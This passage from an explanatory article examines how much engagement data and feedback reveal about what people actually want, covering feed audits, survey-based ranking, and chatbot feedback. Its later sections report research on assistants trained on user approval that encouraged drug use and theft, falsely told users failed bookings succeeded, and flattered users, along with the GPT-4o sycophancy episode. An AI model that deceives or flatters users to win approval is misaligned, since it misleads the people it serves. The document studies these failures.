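People's ratings on Facebook showed less favoritism toward their own group than the engagement-based feed did, but on Twitter, a feed built from people's answers showed more. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favoritism may be partly deliberate, whereas favoritism by race or religion may be more of a reflex that people don't endorse.

The studies also defined groups differently, which could explain some of the contrast. The Facebook study defined the other group by race or religion, which has little bearing on whether a friend's post about a birthday or a new job is worth seeing. The Twitter study grouped tweets by their political leaning, so someone who rejects a tweet from the other side may be rejecting the opinion in it.

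An analyst therefore can't assume that engagement always exaggerates group loyalty. If the analyst lowers the estimated preference for people's own group to correct for quick reactions, the estimate might improve for posts by Facebook friends but get worse for political tweets.

### Two studies of news

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant spent up to a minute scrolling through eight real Facebook posts and reacting instinctively. Each then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of that kind of content they would want in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not interact with them significantly more often. The researchers excluded people who showed no gap between the two tests, so the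 study can't show how common such gaps are.

One participant recalled liking a conspiracy theory post and then being shown many similar ones. In interviews, participants also chose posts from a set of 15 to make an ideal feed for a fictional young person. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random feeds did. If that result held more widely, choosing news by high engagement would match people's idea of a good feed less well than choosing at random. But the engagement came from the posts' original Facebook audience, not the participants, so the result partly reflects a difference between the two groups.

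The participants' feeds were also about as politically mixed as the engagement-based one. This is weak evidence against the drawback that Milli and colleagues found, because people may choose a more balanced mix of news for someone else than for themselves.

Park had a larger and more ordinary sample, drawn from activity in a mobile news app from January to June 2026. Users could list the categories of news that interested them, and for 77 percent of the 698 users whom Park could compare, the category they clicked most was on their list. When Park matched users with other people's lists, the figure was 62 percent. A single category received 69 percent of all clicks, so many lists would include a user's most-clicked category by chance. The 15-point gain from using people's own lists was only about two-fifths of the largest possible gain over chance.

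The match was poorer for the full range of interests. Park divided the number of categories that appeared both on a user's list and among their three most-clicked categories by the number that appeared in either. Someone who listed politics, sport and science but mostly clicked on politics, crime and celebrities would have one category in common out of five, a score of 0.2. The average score was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists.

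Sparse data made the gap look wider than it was. Users with the largest mismatches had typically clicked only twice, and the average score rose to 0.31 among users with at least ten clicks. Such a gap also doesn't show that people regretted what they read. Someone who isn't usually interested in crime news may still be glad to have read about an arrest in their neighborhood.

The agreement also depended on where people clicked. Users could assign weights to their interests, and the category they clicked most had an average weight of 0.195 when they browsed category pages but 0.122 when they clicked headlines. The log records both as clicks, even though opening the science page is a deliberate choice and a headline about an earthquake can attract almost anyone.

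### Why one discount is not enough

People don't want everything they engage with, so an analyst might try to correct for this by multiplying all engagement by a single fraction, or *discount*. For example, the phone experiment described earlier attributed 31 percent of use to self-control problems, so the analyst might give every click, like and reply in the video hour a weight of 0.69.

The audits give several reasons not to apply the same discount to all engagement data. Democrats on X reposted content that matched their values fairly well but replied to content that, on average, didn't, so the same discount would be too harsh for reposts and too lenient for replies. Ranking by predicted engagement had little effect on how satisfied Twitter users were with tweets overall, but it made them less satisfied with political tweets. In the news app, the meaning of a click varied with the page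 it came from.

A discount also can't turn a positive signal into a negative one. If a person mostly replies to posts they object to, a reply should lower the estimate of how much they wanted the post. Multiplying the reply's weight by 0.69, or even by 0.01, still counts the reply in the post's favor.

Averaging across subjects can also hide information. Suppose our viewer wants half the cooking clips in the feed and half the clips of political quarrels. The viewer comments on ten of each, and wants eight of those cooking clips but only two of the quarrels. That is ten of the twenty clips with comments, the same share as in the whole feed, so comments appear uninformative. But if the analyst knows the subject, a comment makes it more likely that the viewer wanted a cooking clip and less likely that they wanted a quarrel. In either case, it reduces the uncertainty about whether the viewer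 wanted the clip from 1 bit to 0.72 bits.

Agan and colleagues propose a correction that can handle such cases. A platform surveys users about a small sample of items, learns which kinds of content have the largest gap between engagement and ratings, and adjusts its predictions for all similar items. Because the adjustment can be negative, it can correct a signal that points the wrong way. The method still assumes that ratings are closer than engagement to what people endorse. It also adjusts by type of content rather than by person, so it would wrongly adjust predictions for a viewer who comments only on quarrels they enjoy.

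With 100 ratings for each combination of signal and subject, the method can estimate the share of items people wanted to within about 10 percentage points. Covering five signals and ten subjects would take 5,000 ratings, or 250 people rating 20 items each. But if replies are as rare as they were on X, a random sample of engagement would need nearly 15,000 ratings to include 100 replies on each of the ten subjects. Sampling by signal, for example by asking people specifically about posts they replied to, would take far fewer ratings.

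## Estimating preference content in bits

Engineers who build recommenders have long treated behavior as evidence of preference rather than a measure of it. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky described a television recommender that had no ratings and learned only from records of what people watched. They argued that the numbers in these records indicate how confident we can be that someone likes a show, not how much they like it. A viewer may watch a favorite film once and a series they only mildly enjoy every week. A single viewing could also mean that the viewer stayed on the channel after the previous show or fell asleep, but these explanations become less likely when someone watches the same show repeatedly.

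Their method turns each record into two numbers. Let r be the number of times a person watched a show in full, so that 70 percent of one viewing counts as 0.7. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the confidence is

c = 1 + αr

with α = 40 in their experiments. A second full viewing raises c from 41 to 81 but leaves p at 1. A show the person never watched has p = 0 and c = 1, the lowest possible confidence, because the person may not have known it existed. When the program fits its predictions, an error on the show watched twice costs 81 times as much as an equal error on the unwatched one.

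Since p is a yes-or-no variable, it holds at most one bit per show, and more viewings can only help an analyst estimate that bit. The confidence c grows without limit as viewings accumulate, which makes sense only if each viewing is new evidence. If someone falls asleep in front of the same channel every night, c becomes very large for a preference they don't have. Measuring preference content requires asking viewers, but Hu and colleagues had no way to ask for ratings, so they couldn't find out which viewers were asleep.

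### From survey answers to bits

The analyst asks people about a random sample of the items the platform showed them, fits a model that predicts their answers from their behavior, and computes the mutual information between the predictions and the answers.

The sample has to include items that people skipped. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that appears only after someone has watched a video for at least seven seconds or reached its halfway point. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but it leaves out most clips that viewers swipe away at once. Our viewer leaves 140 of the 200 clips within five seconds, so the survey would rarely cover those clips. The answers would make the viewer seem more satisfied with the feed than the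 viewer really is, and the analyst could not learn what a quick swipe means.

Answers are also scarce. Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5 percent of video views, and fewer than 2 percent of those surveys get a response, so people rate less than one view in 10,000. At those rates, our viewer would see one survey an hour and answer less than once in 50 hours. An estimate of preference content therefore describes a population of viewers, not an individual. The analyst also has to weight the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and those who don't.

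Li and colleagues support their survey by showing that "satisfied" answers correlate with above-average engagement and "dissatisfied" answers with below-average engagement. This is some evidence that people answer sensibly, but choosing a question because its answers agree with engagement would bias a test of engagement.

The analyst should fit the model on some people's answers and test it on other people's. Apart from sampling error, the result is a minimum, because a better model might extract more information from the same behavior. Careless answers also tend to lower the estimate. However, anything that affects both clicks and answers, such as a passing mood, can raise the estimate even though the analyst learns no more about what people endorse.

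Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. If a yes-or-no signal is unrelated to a yes-or-no answer, a table built from N answers will still show about 1/(2N ln 2), or 0.72/N, bits on average. With 50 answers, that is 0.014 bits. Finer categories increase the error, so five answer options and twenty levels of viewing time require 76 times as many answers to keep it equally small. To correct for this error, the analyst can shuffle the answers among the items many times, recompute the mutual information each time, and subtract the average from the original estimate.

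Finally, some clips please almost everyone, and a model can predict those answers without knowing anything about the viewer's behavior. With X for what the person endorses, E for the exposure and A for the person's actions, the total splits into two parts:

I(X; A, E) = I(X; E) + I(X; A|E)

To measure what the viewer's behavior adds, the analyst fits one model that uses only the clip and its position and another that also uses the behavior. If the first removes 0.05 bits of uncertainty and the second removes 0.12, the behavior adds 0.07 bits.

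### What Facebook's figures imply

In January 2026, Meta published enough figures to make a rough estimate for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. In randomly selected viewing sessions, it asked viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weighted the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, reduced them to yes or no, and compared two ways of predicting them.

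The first was a set of heuristics based on people's past engagement with predefined clusters of interests, according to RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session*, the program of a conference on recommender systems. The second was a small model that Meta trained on the survey answers. Its inputs included features of the video and the main ranking system's predictions of how the viewer would behave.

| | Heuristics | Survey-trained model |
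|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that it predicted) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |

These three percentages determine the full table of predictions and answers. Suppose that M of every 1,000 videos matched the viewer's interests. The heuristics found 0.454M of them and missed 0.546M. Since only 48.3 percent of their predicted matches were real, they predicted 0.454M / 0.483 = 0.940M matches, of which 0.486M were wrong. The errors add up to 1.032M. An accuracy of 59.5 percent means 405 errors per 1,000 videos, so M is about 392. The same steps for the survey-trained model give 394, which is close enough to suggest that the figures describe the same survey data.

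| Per 1,000 videos | Heuristics | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 214 | 133 |
| Videos wrongly predicted to match | 191 | 152 |
| Videos correctly ruled out | 417 | 455 |

Before any prediction, the uncertainty about whether a video matches is H(0.39), or about 0.97 bits. The heuristics predicted a match for 36.9 percent of videos, and 48.3 percent of those did match. Of the remaining 63.1 percent, 34.0 percent matched. The uncertainty that remains is the average over the two groups:

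0.369 × H(0.483) + 0.631 × H(0.340) = 0.952 bits

Subtracting this from the initial 0.966 leaves 0.014 bits per video. For the survey-trained model, the remaining uncertainty is

0.412 × H(0.632) + 0.588 × H(0.227) = 0.845 bits

which leaves 0.12 bits, or about an eighth of the maximum. These are calculations from published percentages rather than results that Meta reported.

Accuracy is misleading for both methods. About 61 percent of videos didn't match, so a program that always predicted "no match" would have been right more often than the heuristics. The heuristics still carry a little information, because the videos they picked were more likely to match than the others, while that program would carry none. The trained model was only 12 percentage points more accurate than the heuristics, but it carried more than eight times as much information.

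The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the survey answers, because the trained model also had much richer inputs. It also doesn't show that people's reactions to a video are nearly uninformative. The heuristics relied on earlier engagement with similar content. The platform uses the trained model's score for ranking, so the model has to produce it before the viewer sees the video. A like or an early swipe on the video itself could add information that neither method had.

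The yes-or-no cutoffs discard information too. A viewer who says a video matches their interests "a lot" may count the same as one who says "a great deal", and a prediction of 55 percent may count the same as one of 95 percent. With the full scales, the behavioral data might carry more than 0.12 bits.

But matching someone's interests is a weaker standard than endorsement. Our viewer is interested in political quarrels but might be happier without them. Suppose viewers endorse four in five of the videos that match their interests and one in five of those that don't, and the model predicts endorsement only by predicting interest. Its 0.12 bits about interest then amount to about 0.04 bits about endorsement. That figure also includes whatever the video's features predict by themselves, so the viewer's behavior probably contributes even less.

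### Asking whether people will return

Another team at the company calculated mutual information directly. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 63,708 answers to a survey question about how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected the answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The survey appeared at random in a video feed, whether or not the person had skipped the video, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for nonresponse.

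The mutual information between these answers and each engagement signal was below 0.15. The text gives no unit, and many programs report nats, which equal 1.44 bits each, so the limit is either 0.15 or 0.22 bits unless the researchers rescaled it in some other way. An answer on a five-point scale can hold at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so in either unit a single signal supplies less than a tenth of that maximum. If most people chose the same one or two options, the answers would contain less information, and each signal's share of it would be somewhat larger.

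Bakhshi and colleagues describe their measure as orthogonal to engagement, which is too strong. For two normally distributed variables, a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to 0.15 bits of mutual information, and a correlation of 0.51 corresponds to 0.15 nats, so a result below 0.15 is consistent with a moderate relationship. The researchers also compared the answers with one signal at a time, and several signals together could carry more information than any one of them.

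A model using past engagement, activity that day, the content and demographic information correctly predicted whether about 78.0 percent of users would come back the next day. Adding each user's answer to a survey question about returning raised this to 83.0 percent. Among users with little recorded history, accuracy rose from 73.0 to 76.0 percent. In the same test, two other questions, which asked whether a video was worth the person's time and how well it matched their interests, did not significantly improve the predictions.

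A question about returning naturally predicts returning best, but people also return out of habit, so the answers aren't necessarily a better guide to endorsement. The question about time is closer to endorsement, and its failure here suggests that next-day visits carry little information about whether a particular video was worth watching, beyond what the behavioral data already show.

### Live tests

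Both teams then used their models to rank videos for some users and compared them with users who didn't get those rankings. The intent-to-return model raised a video's ranking if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76 percent, lowered it if the chance was below 38 percent, and otherwise left it unchanged. The researchers chose the lower threshold so that 60 percent of the demoted videos would be ones the user had no intention of returning for. By that standard, the other 40 percent of demotions were mistakes, leaving aside users with no opinion.

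| | Interest-matching model | Intent-to-return model |
|---|---|---|
| Test | More than 10 million users | 14 days |
| Survey ratings | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | – |
| Engagement | Total engagement +5.2% | Like rate +0.169%, skip rate −0.188% |
| Returning | Higher retention, no figure given | Sessions per user +0.030% |
| Unwanted content | Integrity violations −0.34% | Reported content −1.36%, "not interested" feedback −2.6% |

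The units in the second column are also unclear, because Bakhshi and colleagues label the changes as percentages in their table but as percentage points in its caption. Percentages seem more likely, since the number of sessions per user is not a percentage. If so, the new ranking produced three extra sessions for every 10,000, with a margin of error almost as large as the gain. The reductions in complaints were larger and much more certain.

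The higher survey ratings show that Meta could use its estimates to shift what people saw toward what they said they preferred. However, Meta had trained the model to predict answers to its interest survey, so higher ratings on that survey are weaker evidence than higher ratings on a different one would be. Reports and "not interested" clicks depend less on the survey question, although the second model used negative feedback as one of its inputs.

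Engagement also rose in both tests, so the company apparently sacrificed nothing by making the changes. This doesn't prove that engagement and preference usually agree, because companies are more likely to deploy and write about a new ranking method if it doesn't reduce engagement.

### Inferring value from a rare signal

Because survey answers are scarce, some researchers have tried to infer value mainly from behavior. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. In their model, whether a user values a notification is a hidden yes-or-no variable, V. Clicks, replies and other actions are evidence about V, but none defines it.

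To give V a meaning, the researchers chose an *anchor*, a signal whose relationship to value they were willing to assume. Their anchor was Twitter's "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification they value. They also drew a diagram of how the behaviors depend on V and on one another. For example, a user has to open a notification before replying to the tweet.

Some invented numbers show how the anchor works. Suppose users press "See less often" on 2 percent of the notifications they click but don't value, and on only 0.2 percent of the clicked notifications that also got a reply. If a reply has no separate effect on whether people press the button, then one in ten of the notifications with replies was unvalued, because 2 percent of a tenth is 0.2 percent. The same reasoning gives the probability that a user valued a notification, given any combination of behaviors,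 even though nobody observes V.

Milli and colleagues derived rates like the 2 percent by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and they describe this part of the method as a rough heuristic.

The model estimated the probability that a user valued a notification at 65 percent if they clicked, 77 percent if they watched a video and 93 percent if they replied. It also learned that a long session in the app is stronger evidence of value if the notification brought the user there than if the user was already in the app.

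These results depend heavily on the diagram. An earlier version ignored that people often open a notification before deciding to press "See less often". It put the probability of value at 57 percent after a reply and 32 percent after a click, which is below the model's starting estimate of 50 percent. The researchers preferred the later version partly because its results matched their expectations. That was a reasonable way to find a mistake, but it means the sensible-looking results don't independently confirm the model. The researchers propose testing the model further by comparing its estimates with survey answers.

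The 93 percent figure for replies is especially suspect. In the later study of values on X, the posts Democrats replied to conflicted, on average, with their values. If angry users reply instead of pressing "See less often", then under the anchor, not pressing the button counts as evidence that they valued the notification.

Even if the estimate is right, replies supply little information overall. If the odds that a user valued a notification are even beforehand, a reply removes 0.64 bits of uncertainty about whether they did. But if users reply to one notification in a hundred, that averages only about 0.006 bits per notification.

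*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to YouTube Shorts. Its model first predicts each reaction from the video's length, the viewing session and the user's habits, such as how freely they give likes. It then explains the remaining variation with three hidden quantities, which reflect how much people watch, how readily they respond, and whether their response is positive or negative. The training data include satisfaction surveys and explicit negative feedback as well as engagement.

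When the model scores videos for ranking, it leaves out how readily the user responds, because a tendency to react does not indicate whether the reaction is favorable. In a 14-day live test, the new scores raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 percent. The value of that result depends on how closely the measure reflects what viewers endorse.

The new model predicted likes better than the old one but was slightly worse at predicting whether people would finish a video. Chang and colleagues trace the loss to videos shorter than a minute and interpret the overall pattern as a sign that the new model captures genuine preference better. That is possible, since people finish short videos more easily whatever they think of them. But the loss in accuracy may not reflect better modeling of preference, and only evidence from outside the log can show whether it does.

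### Why more clicks may not help

Adding up the bits in many weak behavioral signals overstates how much they reveal about a preference. Suppose a signal agrees with a person's yes-or-no preference 55 percent of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The signal carries 1 − H(0.55), or about 0.007 bits. A thousand such signals sum to about 7 bits, but a yes-or-no preference contains only 1. The sum is too large because later signals increasingly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

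| Number of signals | Sum of their separate bits | Bits they carry together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | Just under 1 |

In this case volume does help at first. A hundred weak signals resolve about half of the uncertainty, and a thousand resolve nearly all of it. The figures in the last column depend on the assumption that the signals' errors are independent and so tend to cancel out. The confidence formula for television viewing depends on a similar assumption.

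The errors in behavioral data often have a common cause. Suppose that in 30 percent of cases all of a person's clicks run against their preference. They may open every political quarrel, for example, and wish each time that they hadn't. With enough clicks, an analyst can learn exactly what the person tends to do, but still has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about what they want. However many clicks the analyst collects, the total can't exceed

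1 − H(0.3) = 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits

The similarity to the figure for Facebook's survey-trained model is a coincidence. Collecting another decade of clicks from the same person would not raise this limit.

Survey answers could raise the number of bits through the correction by content type that Agan and colleagues propose. If all the reversals involved political quarrels, that correction would recover the full bit.

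Lerman (2026) draws on psychology to reach a similar conclusion in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions dominate behavioral data because they are frequent and easy to predict, while considered judgments leave fewer traces. On this account, longer histories and more detailed tracking would collect more of the wrong signal without closing the gap between engagement and welfare.

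The calculation supports this when the errors are shared, but the limit depends on how common the reversals are. If clicks ran against preferences in 10 percent of cases instead of 30, unlimited clicks could yield 0.53 bits, more than half of the total preference information. At 50 percent they would yield nothing. Lerman offers a theoretical framework but does not measure this proportion, which probably varies by person, subject and type of signal.

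The Facebook figures also suggest that behavioral data can contain more information about preferences than the usual rules extract. Meta still relied heavily on behavior to build the better model, but it used survey answers to interpret that behavior. A company that already has billions of clicks may therefore gain more from another thousand well-chosen survey answers than from another billion clicks.

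### The video hour in bits

If the platform can predict our viewer's interests as well as Facebook's survey-trained model, the hour yields

200 videos × 0.12 bits = 24 bits

The log yields about 3 bits of preference information with the heuristics and 24 with the better model. The answers to all 200 questions about whether a video matched would hold at most 193 bits, so the better model recovers about an eighth of that information. The raw log takes up 3.2 million bits, roughly 130,000 times the 24 bits recovered.

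This estimate applies one platform's rate to another. It also counts information that the platform may already have had before the hour began, because Facebook's model makes its predictions before the viewer reacts. Some of the 24 bits come from earlier sessions or from the videos themselves, and the viewer's swipes and likes during the hour could add to the 24.

Multiplying by 200 also counts every video as a separate preference, though someone who likes one clip about bread will probably like the next. Suppose the 200 clips cover 20 subjects, with ten clips each, and the viewer likes either all or none of the clips on each subject. There are then only 20 preferences to learn. The table treats each prediction as a 70 percent accurate reading of a yes-or-no preference, and such a reading carries 0.12 bits.

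| Assumption | Preference content of the hour |
|---|---|
| All 200 answers and errors are independent | 24 bits |
| Answers are the same within a subject, but errors are independent | 14 bits |
| Answers and errors are both the same within a subject | 2.4 bits |

All three figures concern interest rather than endorsement. If, as assumed earlier, viewers endorse four in five matching videos and one in five others, even the 24 bits fall to about 8. To find out which row is closest to the truth, a platform would have to ask the same people about several clips on the same subject and see how often the model repeats the same mistake. A survey that asks each person about only one video can't measure this, however many people answer it.

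## Signals collected by AI assistants

Chatbots and AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks with other software) record some of the same signals as a video feed, such as time spent and return visits, but they also record what people write. Someone who wants a rye bread recipe can ask a chatbot for one, while a feed viewer can only swipe until one appears. The table lists the main signals a developer can collect and how an analyst might misread them.

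| Signal | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The person liked or disliked the reply | It flattered them, or rightly refused a request |
| Regenerated reply | The first attempt fell short | Curiosity about a second version |
| Copied reply | The text was useful | The person wants to show a friend how bad it is |
| Session length | The conversation is worthwhile | The assistant keeps getting the task wrong |
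| Return visits | The assistant is useful | Habit or emotional attachment |
| Agent's work kept | The person approves of it | Nobody checked it |
| Full conversation | What the person asked for, in words | Most of the text may be the assistant's |

### What developers do with the data

A rating can give a company far more than the rating. OpenAI trains its models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Even after a user opts out, pressing thumbs up or down can let OpenAI train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when someone rates a reply. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, it keeps feedback for five years, the same period as chats that users allow it to train on. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if people have turned off activity saving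 and then send feedback, Google also receives their last 24 hours of chats. A thumbs up or down contains at most one bit of information, so nearly all the data a company receives this way is text the person may not have meant as feedback.

In April 2026, GitHub began training on data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. The data include which suggestions programmers accept or modify. Accepting code is a more serious act than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because the programmer has to work with the result, but people also accept code they have barely read. Higher acceptance rates therefore don't prove that the code was better, though GitHub cites them as evidence that training on data from employees of Microsoft, its owner, improved its models.

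Some companies also use conversations to choose which posts or ads people see. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, chats with its AI would influence the posts and ads it shows in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta excludes subjects such as health, religion and politics from ad selection. OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it matches ads to the current conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads, and the ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. Google says it does not use Gemini chats for advertising.

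Meta compares chatting about hiking to liking a page about it. But the person chatting asked for an answer, and Meta still has to infer that they want more hiking posts.

### Why a request differs from a click

Suppose someone types, "Write a polite email to my landlord about the noise upstairs. Keep it short and ask for a reply by Friday." The request is about 100 characters long and takes about 800 bits to store. It carries about 100 bits of information, using Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English. Some of those bits reflect only the phrasing. If half reflect what the person wants, preference makes up one-sixteenth of the stored text. In the video hour, it was 24 bits out of 3.2 million, so the request is about 8,000 times as dense in preference.

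The advantage shrinks if the analyst counts the whole conversation. If the assistant produces 4,000 characters of hidden reasoning and a 900-character email, the person wrote 2 percent of the text. Google lists generated content and the model's "thinking steps" among the data it collects.

Later messages also depend on what the assistant just wrote, much as clicks depend on what people are shown. If it asks whether the email should be formal or friendly, the answer "friendly" contains at most one bit of information. If it offers to cite housing law and the person types "yes", the person has approved an idea that came from the assistant.

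The request also concerns only one email, so it doesn't show whether the person would want the assistant to point out that their complaint is unfair, or how it should treat other people. Some follow-up messages contain opinions about the assistant's replies, though how many depends on what counts as an opinion. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. About 82 percent expressed no explicit opinion of the previous reply, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. Because praise is so rare, its absence is almost no evidence of whether the person liked the reply. With those proportions, a message's category carries at most 0.74 bits of information on average.

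Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback in the same collection. They read 34 WildChat conversations and marked feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Their broader definition included rephrased requests and requests for missing details, such as a label on a chart's axis. Automatic sorting may also miss feedback, since the language model they tested found only 36 percent of what human readers marked.

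### How well feedback in chat logs predicts judgments

Developers train assistants partly with *reward models*, programs that score possible replies. They usually build these from comparisons that people make for that purpose. Peng and colleagues instead used 186,000 replies from WildChat, labeled according to how the user reacted. Their larger model picked the preferred reply 62.5 percent of the time on a benchmark of human choices between two replies. Eight conventional reward models scored between 59 and 65 percent.

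If the errors are balanced, 62.5 percent accuracy is about 0.05 bits per comparison, and the best conventional model reaches only 0.06. Feedback from ordinary conversations therefore predicts these choices about as well as purpose-made data does, but neither predicts them well, presumably in part because people disagree about which reply is better.

The model's balance between caution and helpfulness depended heavily on how the researchers cleaned the data. Users sometimes object when an assistant is right to refuse a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues overrode this feedback by correcting 572 such labels, about 0.3 percent of the data. Without this correction, their smaller model's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent on tests where refusing was right, but rose from 72.0 to 97.0 percent on harmless requests, where it should have preferred a helpful answer.

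Praise also needs filtering. In logs from a site where people compare chatbots, Liu and colleagues found users praising replies to coax a model into doing something harmful. They also trained two small models to favor praised replies and avoid criticized ones. One model's score on a benchmark of difficult questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3, while the other improved substantially when trained on WildChat.

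Both studies inferred satisfaction from the logs without asking users for a later opinion. They show that the feedback contains information about reply quality, but not how often users would still agree with their feedback the next day.

### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if a developer trained an assistant directly on users' approval. They used language models to play the users. Over several rounds, they trained the assistant, a small model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, toward its highest-rated replies.

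Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The assistant began encouraging drug use and theft because simulated users who wanted that encouragement rewarded it. In another test, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it reported the error, so it began claiming that the booking had succeeded or talking them out of the trip.

In the therapy-like conversations, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users susceptible by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model encouraged harmful behavior in those users and treated the rest normally. Average ratings would hardly reveal this. If approval among the susceptible users rose from 50 to 90 percent, the overall rate would rise by 0.8 points, which would look like a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic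 language also often missed the problem.

The experiment shows what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so, because the researchers wrote the susceptible users into the simulation. Six months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version lavished praise on people. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges more serious effects. Among other things, the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's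 instructions on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made flattery worse in some cases. The company did not say how much each change contributed, so the effect of the ratings alone can't be determined from this episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

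OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices between replies and usage with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to flatter and prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were favorable.

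The ratings, choices and return visits all favored the update, but they were not independent checks. Someone who enjoys a compliment may give the reply a thumbs-up, choose it over a plainer one and use the assistant again. Testing more people would have measured the same reaction more precisely, but it would not have shown whether they approved of it on reflection.

The backlash doesn't settle that either, because it came from the most vocal users, who may not be typical. But the new signals probably misled OpenAI about what its users would endorse, since even users who like the chatbot have little reason to want praise for a bad business plan.

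OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers' judgment, consider trials with volunteers before some releases, and block releases over behavioral problems even when the numbers looked good.

The restored version still had the problem, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. In August, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found the new model cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Users who complained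 about coldness may really have preferred the earlier model, but a count of daily users doesn't show whether people return out of preference or dependence.

### Immediate ratings and later outcomes

Later experiments have compared people's opinions of a reply with other measures of its value. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants discussed policy questions with one version or used it for feedback on emails they had written. The researchers separately measured how often each version answered correctly when a user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

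| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from the flattering versions |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

The fourth version, which flattered mildly, also received ratings similar to the ordinary version's. Participants thus gave lower satisfaction ratings to the most accurate assistant, and rated one that was right 60 percent of the time about the same as one that was right 9 percent of the time. The accuracy scores came from a benchmark rather than the participants' own conversations, so participants may never have seen the errors. Their final email drafts also did not differ significantly in quality, so the accurate version did not help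 them write better emails.

People don't always respond well to flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read about personal and work conflicts and judged replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. They recognized the flattery, and in most conditions they found the most flattering replies less warm than moderately supportive ones. For conflicts in personal relationships, however, perceived warmth rose again at the most flattering level.

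Such conflicts can affect other people. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, those replies also made participants more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. A high rating may accurately reflect that someone liked a reply, even though the reply made it harder for them to make up with a friend.

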